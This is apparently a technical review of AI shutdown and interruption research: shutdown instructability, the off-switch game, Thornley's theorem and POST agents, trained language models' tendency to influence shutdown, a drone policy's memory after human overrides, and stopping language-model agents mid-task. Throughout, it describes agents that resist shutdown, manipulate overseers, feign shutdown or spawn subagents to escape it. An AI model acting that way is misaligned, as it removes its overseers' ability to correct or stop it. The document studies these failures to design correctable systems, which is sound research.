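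In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) start from the result people want and ask what an agent must do to achieve it. In their model, the agent acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent acts again. The agent then either shuts down or continues, and the human receives a utility $U$, where zero is neutral. $H=0$ means the human requests shutdown, and $S=0$ means the agent and any subagents it has created shut down. $U_{S=0}$ is the utility the human would receive if the agent and all its subagents shut down.

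An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** $P(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1$. A request always leads to shutdown.
- **Vigilance:** With probability 1, the human requests shutdown whenever it is the better option given the human's observations $o$. That is, if $\mathbb E[U\mid o]<\mathbb E[U_{S=0}\mid o]$, then $H=0$. The agent has to ensure this, for example by not deceiving the human.
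- **Caution:** $\mathbb E[U_{S=0}]\ge 0$. Shutting the agent down does no expected harm.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent designed to accept shutdown and to make it harmless never leaves the human worse off than neutral on average. Let $W$ be the set of observations after which shutdown is better than continuing.

1. If $o$ is in $W$, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies. What happens is then the same as shutdown, so $\mathbb E[U\mid o]=\mathbb E[U_{S=0}\mid o]$.
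2. If $o$ is not in $W$, continuing is at least as good as shutdown by definition, so $\mathbb E[U\mid o]\ge\mathbb E[U_{S=0}\mid o]$.
3. Averaging over all observations gives $\mathbb E[U]\ge\mathbb E[U_{S=0}]$. Caution makes the right-hand side at least zero, so $\mathbb E[U]\ge0$.

An agent that lacks caution could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the robot is halfway across the road when traffic gets worse, and continuing is now worth −15 while stopping is worth −20. A vigilant operator lets it continue. The robot has not disobeyed any instruction, but the owner is still 15 points worse off.

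The definition allows some manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would let the agent continue because the overall effect is good.

Indifference does not ensure vigilance. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent gets a small reward for manipulating the human, which may also keep the human from requesting a shutdown they want. Agents with utility indifference and agents with causal indifference both manipulate the human for the reward, although neither is trying to prevent the request. The human's expected utility is then −1/4, which is lower than if the agent had shut down.

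Causal indifference handles subagents better than utility indifference does. Carey and Everitt show that causal indifference keeps the agent able to obey shutdown instructions if any policy can, while utility indifference does so only if the agent could still obey no matter what it had done before.

Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that maximises any chosen reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. It works by definition if some policy meets all three conditions. But vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of the human's true utility, and a designer who could specify that utility could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. They therefore suggest approximations. Penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution, and AI advisers that debate a plan's merits could help the human stay vigilant.

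### Caution and terminal sets

Caution, like the terminal set in MPC, is meant to ensure that stopping is safe, but it constrains only the average outcome. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 point in 99 cases out of 100 and −50 in the remaining case. Its expected value is 0.49, so the agent is cautious even though shutdown is occasionally disastrous. A terminal set for a robust controller would exclude any state from which a permitted disturbance could lead to that disaster.

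The two conditions also apply at different times. An MPC plan may pass through states where stopping would be dangerous, such as the middle of a crossroads, as long as it ends in the terminal set. A human may request shutdown at any moment, so a cautious agent has to consider the possibility of shutdown at every point.

A terminal set also comes with a fallback action. An agent that has shut down completely can't apply one, so its last state has to be safe without any control. For complex agents, it may not be clear what shutdown means. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent in charge of a building site should let go of its machinery immediately, which could endanger people nearby, or first take down what it has built. Carey and Everitt note that directly switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous.

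In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) model shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave. The designer can restrict this set to states in which the agent has stopped harmlessly. They study whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will also do so in a slightly different one. Suppose every policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reaches a safe state in fewer than $N$ steps on average. Then, in a similar enough environment, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best possible reaches one in fewer than $N+1$ steps on average.

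The exception is an agent that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state. The result also allows an agent to resist shutdown for a while, as long as it stops later.

### The off-switch game

An agent could also stop at the right times because it understands what people want, even if nobody asks it to. Carey and Everitt call this *shutdown alignment* and show that it can leave the human without control. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the manipulated user requests. The user gets the right result, but if the user simply wanted the chatbot to obey, the expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

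The *off-switch game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) is the best-known argument that an agent trying to learn what people want will let them stop it. In the game, the agent is unsure whether an action is good for the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

In a simplified version, the agent believes that the action is worth $v$ with probability $p$ and $-v$ otherwise. The human knows which is true but makes the wrong choice with probability $e$. The three options are then worth

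$$\text{act: }(2p-1)v,\qquad \text{switch off: }0,\qquad \text{let the human decide: }(p-e)v.$$

If the human never errs, letting the human decide is at least as good as either alternative, whatever the agent believes. The off switch is useful to the agent because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

If the human sometimes errs, an agent that thinks the action is probably good defers only when

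$$e<1-p.$$

The agent therefore defers only if the human's error rate is lower than the agent's own estimated chance of being wrong. An agent that is 80% sure defers to anyone who errs less than 20% of the time, while one that is 99% sure requires an error rate below 1%. This is reasonable if the agent's confidence is justified, but the agent ignores the off switch when it is confidently wrong, which is when the switch matters most.

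Carey and Everitt make the same criticism of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the broader method behind the game. In this method, an agent learns a human's goals while helping to achieve them. They describe an agent that manipulates a human and then uses its model of the distortion to decode the human's distorted request. If the model is right, this agent does better than one that obeys without manipulating the human, which gets a payoff of 2/3. If the model is wrong, the human gets −2/3, which is worse than shutdown.

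Soares and colleagues raised a related objection two years before the game. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what that involves. The agent is uncertain about what satisfies people but has no doubt that it should maximise their satisfaction, which is the part the programmers got wrong. It might therefore investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

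Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) covers the resulting dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed the method. The institute objects that once an agent has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it no longer gains anything by letting them decide.

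### Thornley's shutdown theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that a wide class of agents will try to influence their shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the theorem's six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
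- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- It is indifferent when probability shifts between outcomes it considers equally good.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens afterwards.

Under these conditions, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and will press the button itself if it prefers the outcome it expects after one. Thornley also shows that more patient agents will give up more to influence whether the button is pressed.

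Thorstad objects that nobody in this model has asked the agent to stop, and a request can change what an agent does. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing may end badly, so the agent may come to prefer stopping. An agent that respects people's wishes would also care whether it had tampered with the button after such a request, and caring about this violates the last condition.

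This reply depends on the agent respecting people's wishes or trusting their judgement. People want a shutdown button partly in case training fails to produce such an agent. Thorstad accepts that training may be imperfect but sees a large gap between an agent that sometimes does the wrong thing and one that ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe. He argues that anyone who uses the theorem as evidence of existential risk has to show that agents that ignore such warnings are likely.

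### Agents with no preference about when they stop

An agent that was exactly indifferent between running for a long time and running for a short time would leave the shutdown button alone. But for most agents, a slight improvement to the longer run would end that indifference and give them a reason to prevent shutdown.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. These agents prefer some ten-minute runs to other ten-minute runs, but have no preference between any ten-minute run and any twenty-minute run. Improving a run therefore doesn't make them prefer it to a run of a different length. Human preferences sometimes work like this. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer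 mint with chips to plain mint.

"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a rule for uncertain situations called *Neutrality+*. If plans $X$ and $Y$ could both end after any of the same set of lengths $L$, the agent chooses $X$ whenever

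$$\sum_{l\in L}u_l(X)>\sum_{l\in L}u_l(Y),$$

where $u_l(X)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the run has length $l$. The probabilities of the different lengths do not appear, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

The delivery robot's run is short if it is stopped and long if it finishes. The road scores $10-20=-10$, the pavement $8+6=14$ and the tunnel $9-5=4$, so the robot takes the pavement. As with causal indifference, it prepares for a stop without trying to avoid one. The tunnel's score assumes that something, perhaps a breakdown, could stop the robot there. If nothing could, the rule would not apply to the tunnel, and the robot might choose it at random.

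Neutrality+ can lead an agent to turn down a large gain in expected score. Suppose a short run is worth 2 points and a long run 100, and the two are equally likely. The agent could give up 1 point to raise the chance of a long run to 99%. This would increase its expected score from 51 to about 98, but the agent refuses because it would lose a point at either length. For the same reason, it won't give up points to resist shutdown.

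Thorstad considers this drawback serious, because longer runs are often better for the agent's users too. In his example, an agent can press a button to gain time and collect more coins. A POST agent presses it in only half of its runs, however many coins the extra time would bring. The number of coins it misses can therefore grow without limit, although with two possible lengths it still collects at least half as many on average as an agent that always picks the better length. Thorstad leaves open whether the drawback is acceptable, which depends partly on how readily other agents would resist shutdown.

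### Training and testing indifference to shutdown

To train such agents, Thornley and his co-authors use a reward called DReST. The agent repeats the same task several times without remembering its earlier attempts. For collecting a coin of value $c$ on attempt $i$, it receives

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of possible run lengths, $a$ is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length, $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two lengths, $\lambda=0.9$, and the agent has chosen the long one in eight of its first ten runs. Another long run multiplies its reward by 0.73, and a short one by 1.37. Since the agent can't remember which length it has chosen more often, its best policy is to pick each length with equal probability and then collect as much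 as it can.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) first tested the method on simple agents in gridworlds. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) then trained neural networks and tested them on new grids. It measured *neutrality*, which reaches 1 when an agent picks two lengths equally often, and *usefulness*, the share of available coins the agent collects for the length it has chosen. Agents trained with two standard algorithms scored about 0.75 on both measures, which for neutrality is about what an agent would score if it chose one length 79% of the time. The trained agents also scored 11% and 18% higher on usefulness than agents trained with an ordinary reward, perhaps because choosing at random reduced overfitting.

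A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After training on 2,048 written tasks, both chose long and short runs almost equally often and almost always picked the best run of each length. A harder test used 500 new prompts in which the model could make a long run more likely by accepting a lower score at every length. Doing so would raise its expected score, but Neutrality+ forbids it.

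| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

Training clearly improves Qwen's behavior but falls far short of a guarantee, and its practical effect depends on how the model picks its answer. If the trained model always takes the most likely option, it almost never influences shutdown. If it samples from its probabilities, as language models often do, it would still give something up to influence shutdown on about 30% of these prompts.

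Training also had a broader effect on Llama than its trainers intended. The model tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length, although Neutrality+ permits such influence in that case. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model was told explicitly in its prompts that it could influence a human overseer to get a longer run. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

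POST does not by itself ensure that any agents a POST agent builds will also obey shutdown commands. In a comment on the later version, one author concedes that a POST agent would create subagents if doing so looked useful enough for every possible run length. The author expects the danger to be limited, because exact copies would share the original's neutrality and a POST agent would not give anything up to hide its actions from people who might stop it.

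## A drone policy that resumes after an override

When a pilot steers a drone around another aircraft for two seconds and then lets go, the drone has to take back control, unlike an agent that shuts down for good. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda, Guo and Tsourdos of Cranfield University studied what happens after such an override when the drone's navigation policy is a neural network with a memory. The policy had finished training, so an override could not change its rule for choosing actions, but it could change what the network remembered. In simulation, this made later collisions more likely.

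### What the drone has to remember

The simulated drone flies at a constant 1.5 m/s across a square 20 m wide. Ten other aircraft move at 0.5 m/s and change heading at random. The policy sets the drone's turn rate ten times a second, up to a maximum of 60° per second. A flight succeeds if the drone reaches its destination in time without a collision.

The policy receives the positions of at most three aircraft within 8 m, with fresh data only every two to six steps, and 15% of the time it receives none. The destination is visible for five steps and then hidden for forty, during which the drone covers 6 m. A policy without memory succeeded in only about 10% of flights with three other aircraft. A policy with memory succeeded in more than 75% of flights at every stage of training and progressed to ten aircraft.

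The memory is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of *recurrent* network, which feeds part of its output at one step back in at the next. It updates by

$$c_t=g^{f}_t\odot c_{t-1}+g^{i}_t\odot\tilde c_t,\qquad z_t=g^{o}_t\odot\tanh(c_t).$$

Here $c_t$ is the stored memory, a list of 64 numbers, and $\tilde c_t$ is new content that the network computes from the current observation and its previous output $z_{t-1}$. The gates $g$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much old memory is kept, how much new content is added, and how much of the memory reaches the output $z_t$, which the policy uses to choose the drone's turn. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If a forget gate $g^f$ stays at 0.95, 36% of an entry's original value remains after 20 steps, so content stored during an override can influence the drone for some time afterwards.

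To find out what the memory contains, Conrad and colleagues fitted *probes*, linear formulas that estimate a quantity from $z_t$. A probe scores 1 if its estimates are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average. Probes for the drone's current position scored 0.80–0.86, and the probe for its current distance to the nearest aircraft scored 0.72. Probes for the same quantities one second earlier scored 0.72–0.84, and those for three seconds earlier scored 0.55–0.64. A probe for the distance to the nearest aircraft three seconds later scored 0.69, so the memory also contained some information about the future.

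### How an override disturbs the memory

During an override, the network keeps taking in observations and proposing turns, but the drone carries out the supervisor's turns instead. The observations include the recent turns the drone actually made, so the network could in principle keep track of the drone's position, but they do not show whether the network or the supervisor chose those turns.

An override can be evidence about traffic the policy cannot see. If a supervisor who can see a hidden aircraft on the right turns the drone left, the turn suggests that something is on the right. If the policy chooses the same turn itself, it learns nothing new about the traffic from the turn. A network that cannot tell who chose the turn has to interpret both cases in the same way. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses a related error in sequence models, which can mistake their own actions for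 evidence about the task. The paper's remedy is to treat actions the model has generated as interventions, so that the model learns about the task only from their effects.

After handback, the probes recovered less from the drone's memory than in undisturbed flights. The drop was largest for the policy's own next action and for past events. It was smaller for current positions, probably because new observations soon replaced the missing information. The network may still store the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read, so a lower score does not prove that it has disappeared. Conrad and colleagues reduced this problem by also fitting separate probes to the overridden flights.

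### Matched flights

To isolate the effect of an override, Conrad and colleagues flew each scenario twice, with the same start, destination and random seed for the traffic. The policy flew the whole reference flight, while in the other flight a supervisor took over at step 100 or 140 for 10 or 20 steps. Each setting had 500 pairs. Their model extends Langlois and Everitt's modified-action decision process to an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, and adds a rule for when control returns to the policy.

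Two measures compare the flights in each pair:

- The *post-handback collision rate* is the share of pairs in which the overridden flight collides after handback and the reference flight does not.
- The *lost-success rate* is the share in which the overridden flight fails and the reference flight succeeds.

Both exclude pairs with a collision during the override or within 15 steps of handback, so that a crash does not count against the policy when the supervisor returns control just before it. They therefore do not cover the danger in the first second and a half after handback.

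The supervisors ranged from helpful to hostile:

| Supervisor | What it does | Lost-success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Oracular | Steers toward the destination and around traffic, knowing every true position | Lowest at both durations |
| Max-separation | Turns away from the nearest aircraft and ignores the destination | About 18% |
| Handcrafted | Avoids traffic and seeks the destination, using only what the policy sees | 18–20% after 10 steps, 23% after 20 |
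| Hold-heading | Flies straight on, as a drone might after losing its radio link | 18–20% after 10 steps, 23% after 20 |
| Antagonistic | Steers toward traffic and away from the destination, but avoids an immediate collision | 25% after 10 steps, 30% after 20 |

The policy had met all of these during training except hold-heading. Even well-meant overrides caused some flights to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

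These rates probably overstate the net harm, because they do not subtract the flights that an override rescued. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of flights, and an override only redraws the outcome at random, with the same chance of success. In 16% of pairs, the reference flight would succeed and the overridden one would fail. For a policy that succeeds in 95% of flights, that figure would be only about 5%, so a more reliable policy looks more robust on this measure even if overrides affect it no differently.

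### Transplanting the memory

An override both moves the drone and changes its memory, and either change could cause a later crash. To separate the two effects, Conrad and colleagues replayed the undisturbed flight up to the moment of handback, then replaced the drone's memory with the memory from the overridden flight, keeping its position, heading and current observation the same. The overrides in this test lasted 20 steps and began at step 60 or 100.

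The transplant increased the post-handback collision rate "by 4.6%", which almost certainly means percentage points. A relative increase would be meaningless because the measure counts only pairs in which the altered flight collides and the undisturbed one does not, so the undisturbed rate is zero by definition. The memory alone therefore caused a collision in about one flight in 22. In a separate experiment, complete overrides led to collisions in about 15% of pairs, so the drone's displacement probably matters at least as much as the memory.

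The experiment does not show whether the overridden memory is harmful in itself or only because it comes from another flight. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) tests robot policies with similar swaps, taking the replacement memory from either the robot's own history or another episode. A comparable control for the drone would transplant memory from a different undisturbed flight. If that caused as many collisions, the override would not be the cause.

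Other evidence does connect the memory to the failures. When Conrad and colleagues sorted flights by how much the probes' accuracy had dropped, the lost-success rate rose from 39% in the quarter of flights with the smallest drop to 54% in the quarter with the largest. The association remained after they controlled for the drone's displacement, its heading error and its distance from the nearest aircraft at handback.

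Conrad and colleagues also fed the overridden and reference networks identical observations after handback, and the difference between the two memories shrank quickly. It shrank much more slowly in real flights. They attribute the slower decline to a feedback loop in which an altered memory leads to different turns, the turns take the drone to different places, and the observations there keep the memories different.

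### One long override, several short ones, and a reset

The lost-success rate was lower when the supervisor split twenty steps of override into several shorter overrides. It was about 30% for four overrides of five steps, 37% for two of ten, and 48% for one of twenty. The rate for three overrides of ten steps was only about 35%, even though they totaled thirty steps.

The longest unbroken override predicted failure better than the total time under override, because between overrides the policy could gather observations from its own flying and partly repair its memory. A brief pause between overrides does not help the car in front of the barrier in this way.

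The rates are comparable only within this experiment. A single 20-step override caused 48% of missions to fail in it but at most 30% in the comparison of supervisors, and Conrad and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Wiping the memory at handback, an obvious remedy, made collisions more frequent. It removes false information but leaves the drone with no record of the traffic or the destination. The drone may then have to fly for up to four seconds before the destination reappears. Freezing or hiding the observations during the override did not reliably help either.

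### Telling the network about the override

Conrad and colleagues instead gave the network two extra inputs, the turn it had proposed at the previous step and a flag that is 1 if a supervisor replaced that turn. The flag does not identify the supervisor or the reason. A separate set of network layers processes the two inputs before they join the rest, in one of three ways:

- **Dual-feature:** The network puts the override information next to the ordinary observations, and both update one shared memory.
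- **Dual-memory:** One LSTM stores the observations and another stores the override information. The policy combines them only when it chooses a turn.
- **Gated:** The override information rescales the observations before they enter the memory. If $e$ is the list of features from the observations, the memory receives $\alpha\odot e+\delta$, where the network computes $\alpha$ and $\delta$ from the override inputs.

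All three flew at least about as well as the standard network when nobody intervened, and better when somebody did:

| Test | Measure | Standard network | Networks told of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled overrides | Post-handback collisions | 0.15 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Scheduled overrides | Lost successes | 0.23 | 0.07–0.14 |
| Supervisor likely to step in when traffic is close | Lost successes | About 0.47 | 0.24–0.38 |
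| Human operator | Lost successes | About 0.65 | 0.21–0.25 |

The standard network received the same training with overrides, so exposure to overrides alone does not explain the gains. The dual-feature design, which adds the least structure, was among the best. This suggests that having the information matters more than storing it in an elaborate way.

When a supervisor stepped in every time another aircraft came within 2 m, the dual-memory network lost about 47% of missions, hardly fewer than the standard network, while the dual-feature network lost about 24%. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the dual-memory network receives the override information too late, because the information affects only the choice of turn and not what the network stores about the traffic.

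A designer can also choose a better moment for handback. *AutoIntervene* (2026), a method for collecting human corrections while a robot learns from demonstrations, returns control to the policy only when the robot's state and the policy's proposed action both resemble the demonstrations again. Checking the proposed action might catch a policy whose memory has become unreliable even though the machine is in a safe place. The tests measured how well robots learned from the corrections, but not how safely they resumed.

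### Training through an override

The networks can learn what the flag means only if training includes overrides. The share of training flights with an override rose from zero to half over the first two million of five million steps. Each of these flights had one override, which started at a random time and lasted 5 to 20 steps.

The training method is PPO, the policy-gradient method that Ju, Peters and Arenz used for their four-legged robot. For each action, PPO estimates an *advantage* $\hat A_t$, which is how much better the flight went than expected, and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. This goes wrong during an override. If the policy proposes a left turn into traffic and the supervisor turns right, the flight may go well, and PPO would credit the left turn. Conrad and colleagues therefore use

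$$\tilde A_t=\begin{cases}\hat A_t & \text{if the policy chose the action,}\\ 0 & \text{if a supervisor did.}\end{cases}$$

Rainbow needed a similar correction in the off-switch gridworld. The network's memory still processes the masked steps, and they also train its estimate of future reward, so the network can learn to carry its memory across an override. Discarding the steps, as El Mhamdi and colleagues do, would leave gaps in the sequence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise recommends recording the proposed action separately from the executed one when a human takes over.

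The mask does not make the policy indifferent to overrides, because the advantage of a turn made just before an override still includes what happens during the override. In training, overrides came at random times, so the policy could not influence them. If the supervisor had stepped in whenever traffic came close, the same update could have taught the policy to avoid overrides as well as traffic.

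### Two dimensions and one operator

The results come from a flat world with simplified sensors and traffic, where the drone flies at a constant speed. Real drones also climb and descend, and their data links have delays. Conrad and colleagues call for repeating the training from more random starting points (*training seeds*), because one network may outperform another by luck.

One person flew all the human overrides, 40 for each network, and chose when to intervene and how to steer, so the overrides were not identical across networks. With 40 flights, a rate of 0.65 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.15. The gap between 0.65 and 0.25 is too large to be chance, but the test cannot rank the three new designs.

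The study offers no proof of safety. The networks have no safe set or terminal set, and even the best one collided in about 4% of pairs. A safety filter could catch some of the dangerous turns after handback, but it would not restore the memory.

### Controllers with a memory of one number

MPC largely avoids this failure because it replans from the measured state at every step. An override doesn't give it incorrect information about the past, though the override may leave MPC without a feasible plan.

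Conrad and colleagues make a similar argument about simple stabilising controllers, including *PID* controllers, and list overrides as "not relevant" to them. But a standard PID controller has a memory too. It computes its command from the error $e$, the difference between the desired and measured values:

$$v=K\left(e+\frac1{T_i}\int e\,dt+T_d\frac{de}{dt}\right).$$

The integral adds up past errors. It lets a cruise control hold its speed on a hill, because the sum grows until the engine makes up for the slope. Åström and Hägglund (1995) estimate in *PID Controllers* that more than 95% of industrial process-control loops are of this type. They also describe *integrator windup*, which happens when the machine does not carry out the command. The error persists, the integral keeps growing, and the controller later has to overshoot to bring the integral back down.

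Suppose a cruise control has a target of 25 m/s and commands an acceleration of $0.4e+I$, where the integral $I$ grows by $0.04e$ each second. Ignore air resistance. On a flat road, the driver takes over and holds the car at 23 m/s for 20 seconds behind a lorry. If the controller keeps adding up the error, $I$ reaches 1.6 m/s². The outcome after handback depends on what the designer does with this number:

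| Treatment of the integral | Value at handback | First command | Highest speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to accumulate | 1.6 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² | 28.0 m/s |
| Reset to zero | 0 | 0.8 m/s² | 25.3 m/s |
| Matched to the driver | −0.8 m/s² | 0 | 25 m/s, without overshoot |

A reset looks adequate here only because the road is flat. On a 6% slope, the car needs about 0.6 m/s² of extra acceleration to hold its speed, and the controller stores that information in the integral. If the driver hands back control at exactly 25 m/s and the controller resets the integral, the car loses that information, much as the drone lost useful memory, and slows by 1.1 m/s before it recovers.

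### Matching the memory to what the machine did

The usual remedy is *back-calculation*. The controller compares its own command $v$ with the action $u$ that the machine carried out, and feeds the difference into the integral:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{K}{T_i}\,e+\frac{1}{T_t}\,(u-v).$$

When the controller is in control, $u=v$ and the extra term vanishes. During an override, the term pulls the controller's command toward the driver's. With $T_t=1$ second, the cruise control's command settles 0.08 m/s² above the driver's, so the car barely jolts when the driver hands back control. Engineers call this *bumpless transfer*. A shorter $T_t$ gives a closer match, but Åström and Hägglund warn that in controllers with a derivative term, a brief false reading could then accidentally reset the integral.

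The method also works when a physical limit, rather than a human, prevents the machine from carrying out a command. If a valve is already fully open, for example, the same term stops the integral from winding up. Industrial products include the method as standard. Rockwell Automation's PID instruction recalculates its integral in manual mode so that its output follows the operator's setting, according to the company's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)*.

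The drone's new inputs supply much the same information. The network receives the turn it proposed, and its ordinary observations include the turn the drone made, so it can compute the difference. The network must learn how to use that difference, whereas a PID designer can calculate the correction.

Controllers with a larger memory need a more general method. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) describes a turbine that switches between two controllers. When it switches, it sets the incoming controller's internal state to the one that best explains the turbine's actual last input and output. A recurrent policy could, in principle, search for a memory that fits the recent flight in the same way. Conrad and colleagues leave repairing a faulty memory to future work.

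MPC also needs this care when it cannot measure the whole state, because it then estimates the missing parts from past measurements and the commands it treats as carried out. MathWorks' *Switch Controller Online and Offline with Bumpless Transfer* simulates an operator taking over from an MPC controller for 90 time units. If the controller receives the operator's input, it resumes smoothly. Otherwise, it calculates as if its own commands were reaching the machine, so its output climbs to the limit, its state estimate drifts, and handback causes a large jolt. An unrecorded insulin injection can cause the same kind of error in an insulin pump's estimates.

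Kennedy and colleagues' platoon controller keeps its last command up to date while the driver is in control, so when it takes over again, it starts from what the driver was doing.

### The Nagoya crash

When a human and an automated system give conflicting commands, the effects can also build up in a physical part of the machine. On 26 April 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R, crashed on approach to Nagoya, Japan. Seven of the 271 people on board survived, according to the NTSB (1994), the US accident investigator.

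Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission gives its official account in *Causes*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration posted online in 2022. The first officer accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway, and the crew then engaged the autopilots while this mode was still active. The first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward to continue the landing, and the horizontal stabiliser on the tail moved to its full nose-up position. No warning alerted the crew directly to the stabiliser's movement. When the captain took over and abandoned the landing, the aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed.

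The stabiliser behaved much like a wound-up integral. It moved further the longer the pilot resisted the autopilot, and its position still affected the aircraft after the captain had decided not to land. The investigators also listed other causes, including poor crew coordination and an automatic function that added thrust and pitched the nose up further.

In its *Safety Recommendations*, the commission asked that Airbus consider a function to stop the stabiliser from moving against the pilot during a prolonged override, and study warnings for a stabiliser that moves for too long. US federal regulations (eCFR) require that an autopilot create no potential hazard when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls.

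## Stopping a language-model agent in the middle of a task

Like the drone in the previous section, a language-model agent has a memory that affects how it continues after an interruption. Its memory is mostly text, and its actions change files, databases and bank balances. Stopping it is usually easy, because the program that runs it can stop calling the model for the next action, but dealing with the half-finished work it leaves behind is harder.

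### One tool call at a time

A language model takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add tools, such as a file editor or a payment service, and an ordinary program that they call a *harness*. The harness repeats four steps:

1. It gives the model the user's request, descriptions of the tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a *tool call*, which is a request to run one tool with particular inputs.
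3. The harness runs the tool.
4. The harness adds the result to the record and returns to the first step.

This resembles receding-horizon control, but the agent usually has no equations that predict what an action will do, and nothing requires its plan to end in a terminal set. A single request can also start a long sequence of actions. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a prompt led to around ten actions on average and sometimes to more than 100.

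During a pause, the harness requests no new actions but keeps the record. If someone edits the files before the agent resumes, the record will be out of date. In a redirection, the user adds a new instruction and the model continues from the same record, which still contains all the assumptions the model made under the old instruction. A stop ends the loop permanently but doesn't undo changes the agent has already made.

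None of these necessarily halts a tool that is already running. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of spoken assistants, warns that silencing an assistant may not stop an action it has already started, such as a booking. A stop also has to reach any subagents the agent has started. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), the agent handed at least one task to a subagent.

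### A guarantee without a safe set

A car's safe set follows from its brakes and the distance to the barrier. For a language-model agent, usually nobody has written down which states are acceptable, so the designer has to do that first. Let $A$ be the set of states in which a company could leave its systems indefinitely with no agent running. If the task takes the systems through the states $s_0,\dots,s_n$, every stopping point is harmless if

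$$s_i\in A\qquad\text{for every } i .$$

The list has to include states partway through an action, because a stop can arrive while a tool is writing.

A weaker guarantee allows unacceptable states along the way, provided that a recovery procedure $R$ can repair each of them:

$$R(s_i)\in A\qquad\text{for every } i .$$

$R$ has the same role as the fallback in a terminal set, but something other than the agent has to carry out $R$, because the agent may no longer be running. Requiring every $s_i$ to be in $A$ is stricter than Carey and Everitt's caution, which limits only expected harm.

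### Moving 1,000 customer records

Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, and an operator stops it after 600. $A$ contains the states in which each customer has exactly one current record and every program that needs the record can find it.

The simplest method is to write in place. The agent copies a record to the new database, deletes it from the old one and moves on to the next. If the agent is stopped after 600 records, a billing program that reads only the old database misses those 600 customers. A stop partway through record 601 leaves that customer with two records if the agent copies before it deletes, and possibly none if it deletes first.

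Databases can prevent half-moved records with *transactions*, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent moves 1,000 records in batches of 250 and is stopped after 600, the databases undo the 100 moves in the unfinished third batch, leaving 500 records in each database. No record is missing or duplicated, but the data is still split, so the stop is harmless only if every program can read both databases. A single batch of 1,000 avoids the split, but a stop after 600 then undoes all 600 moves. A long transaction may also block other programs from updating the records. The two databases also need a way to commit their changes together.

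A third method, which database engineers call a *saga*, combines checkpoints with compensating actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga splits a long transaction into small ones and gives each an operation that can undo its effects. Here the agent logs every record it finishes, and the compensating action copies the record back and deletes it from the new database. After the stop, the operator can either resume at record 601 or undo the 600 moves, which would take ten minutes at one second each. The data remains split between the two databases until one of these finishes. Restoring an old record would also erase any change made in the new database since the move, such as a customer's new address.

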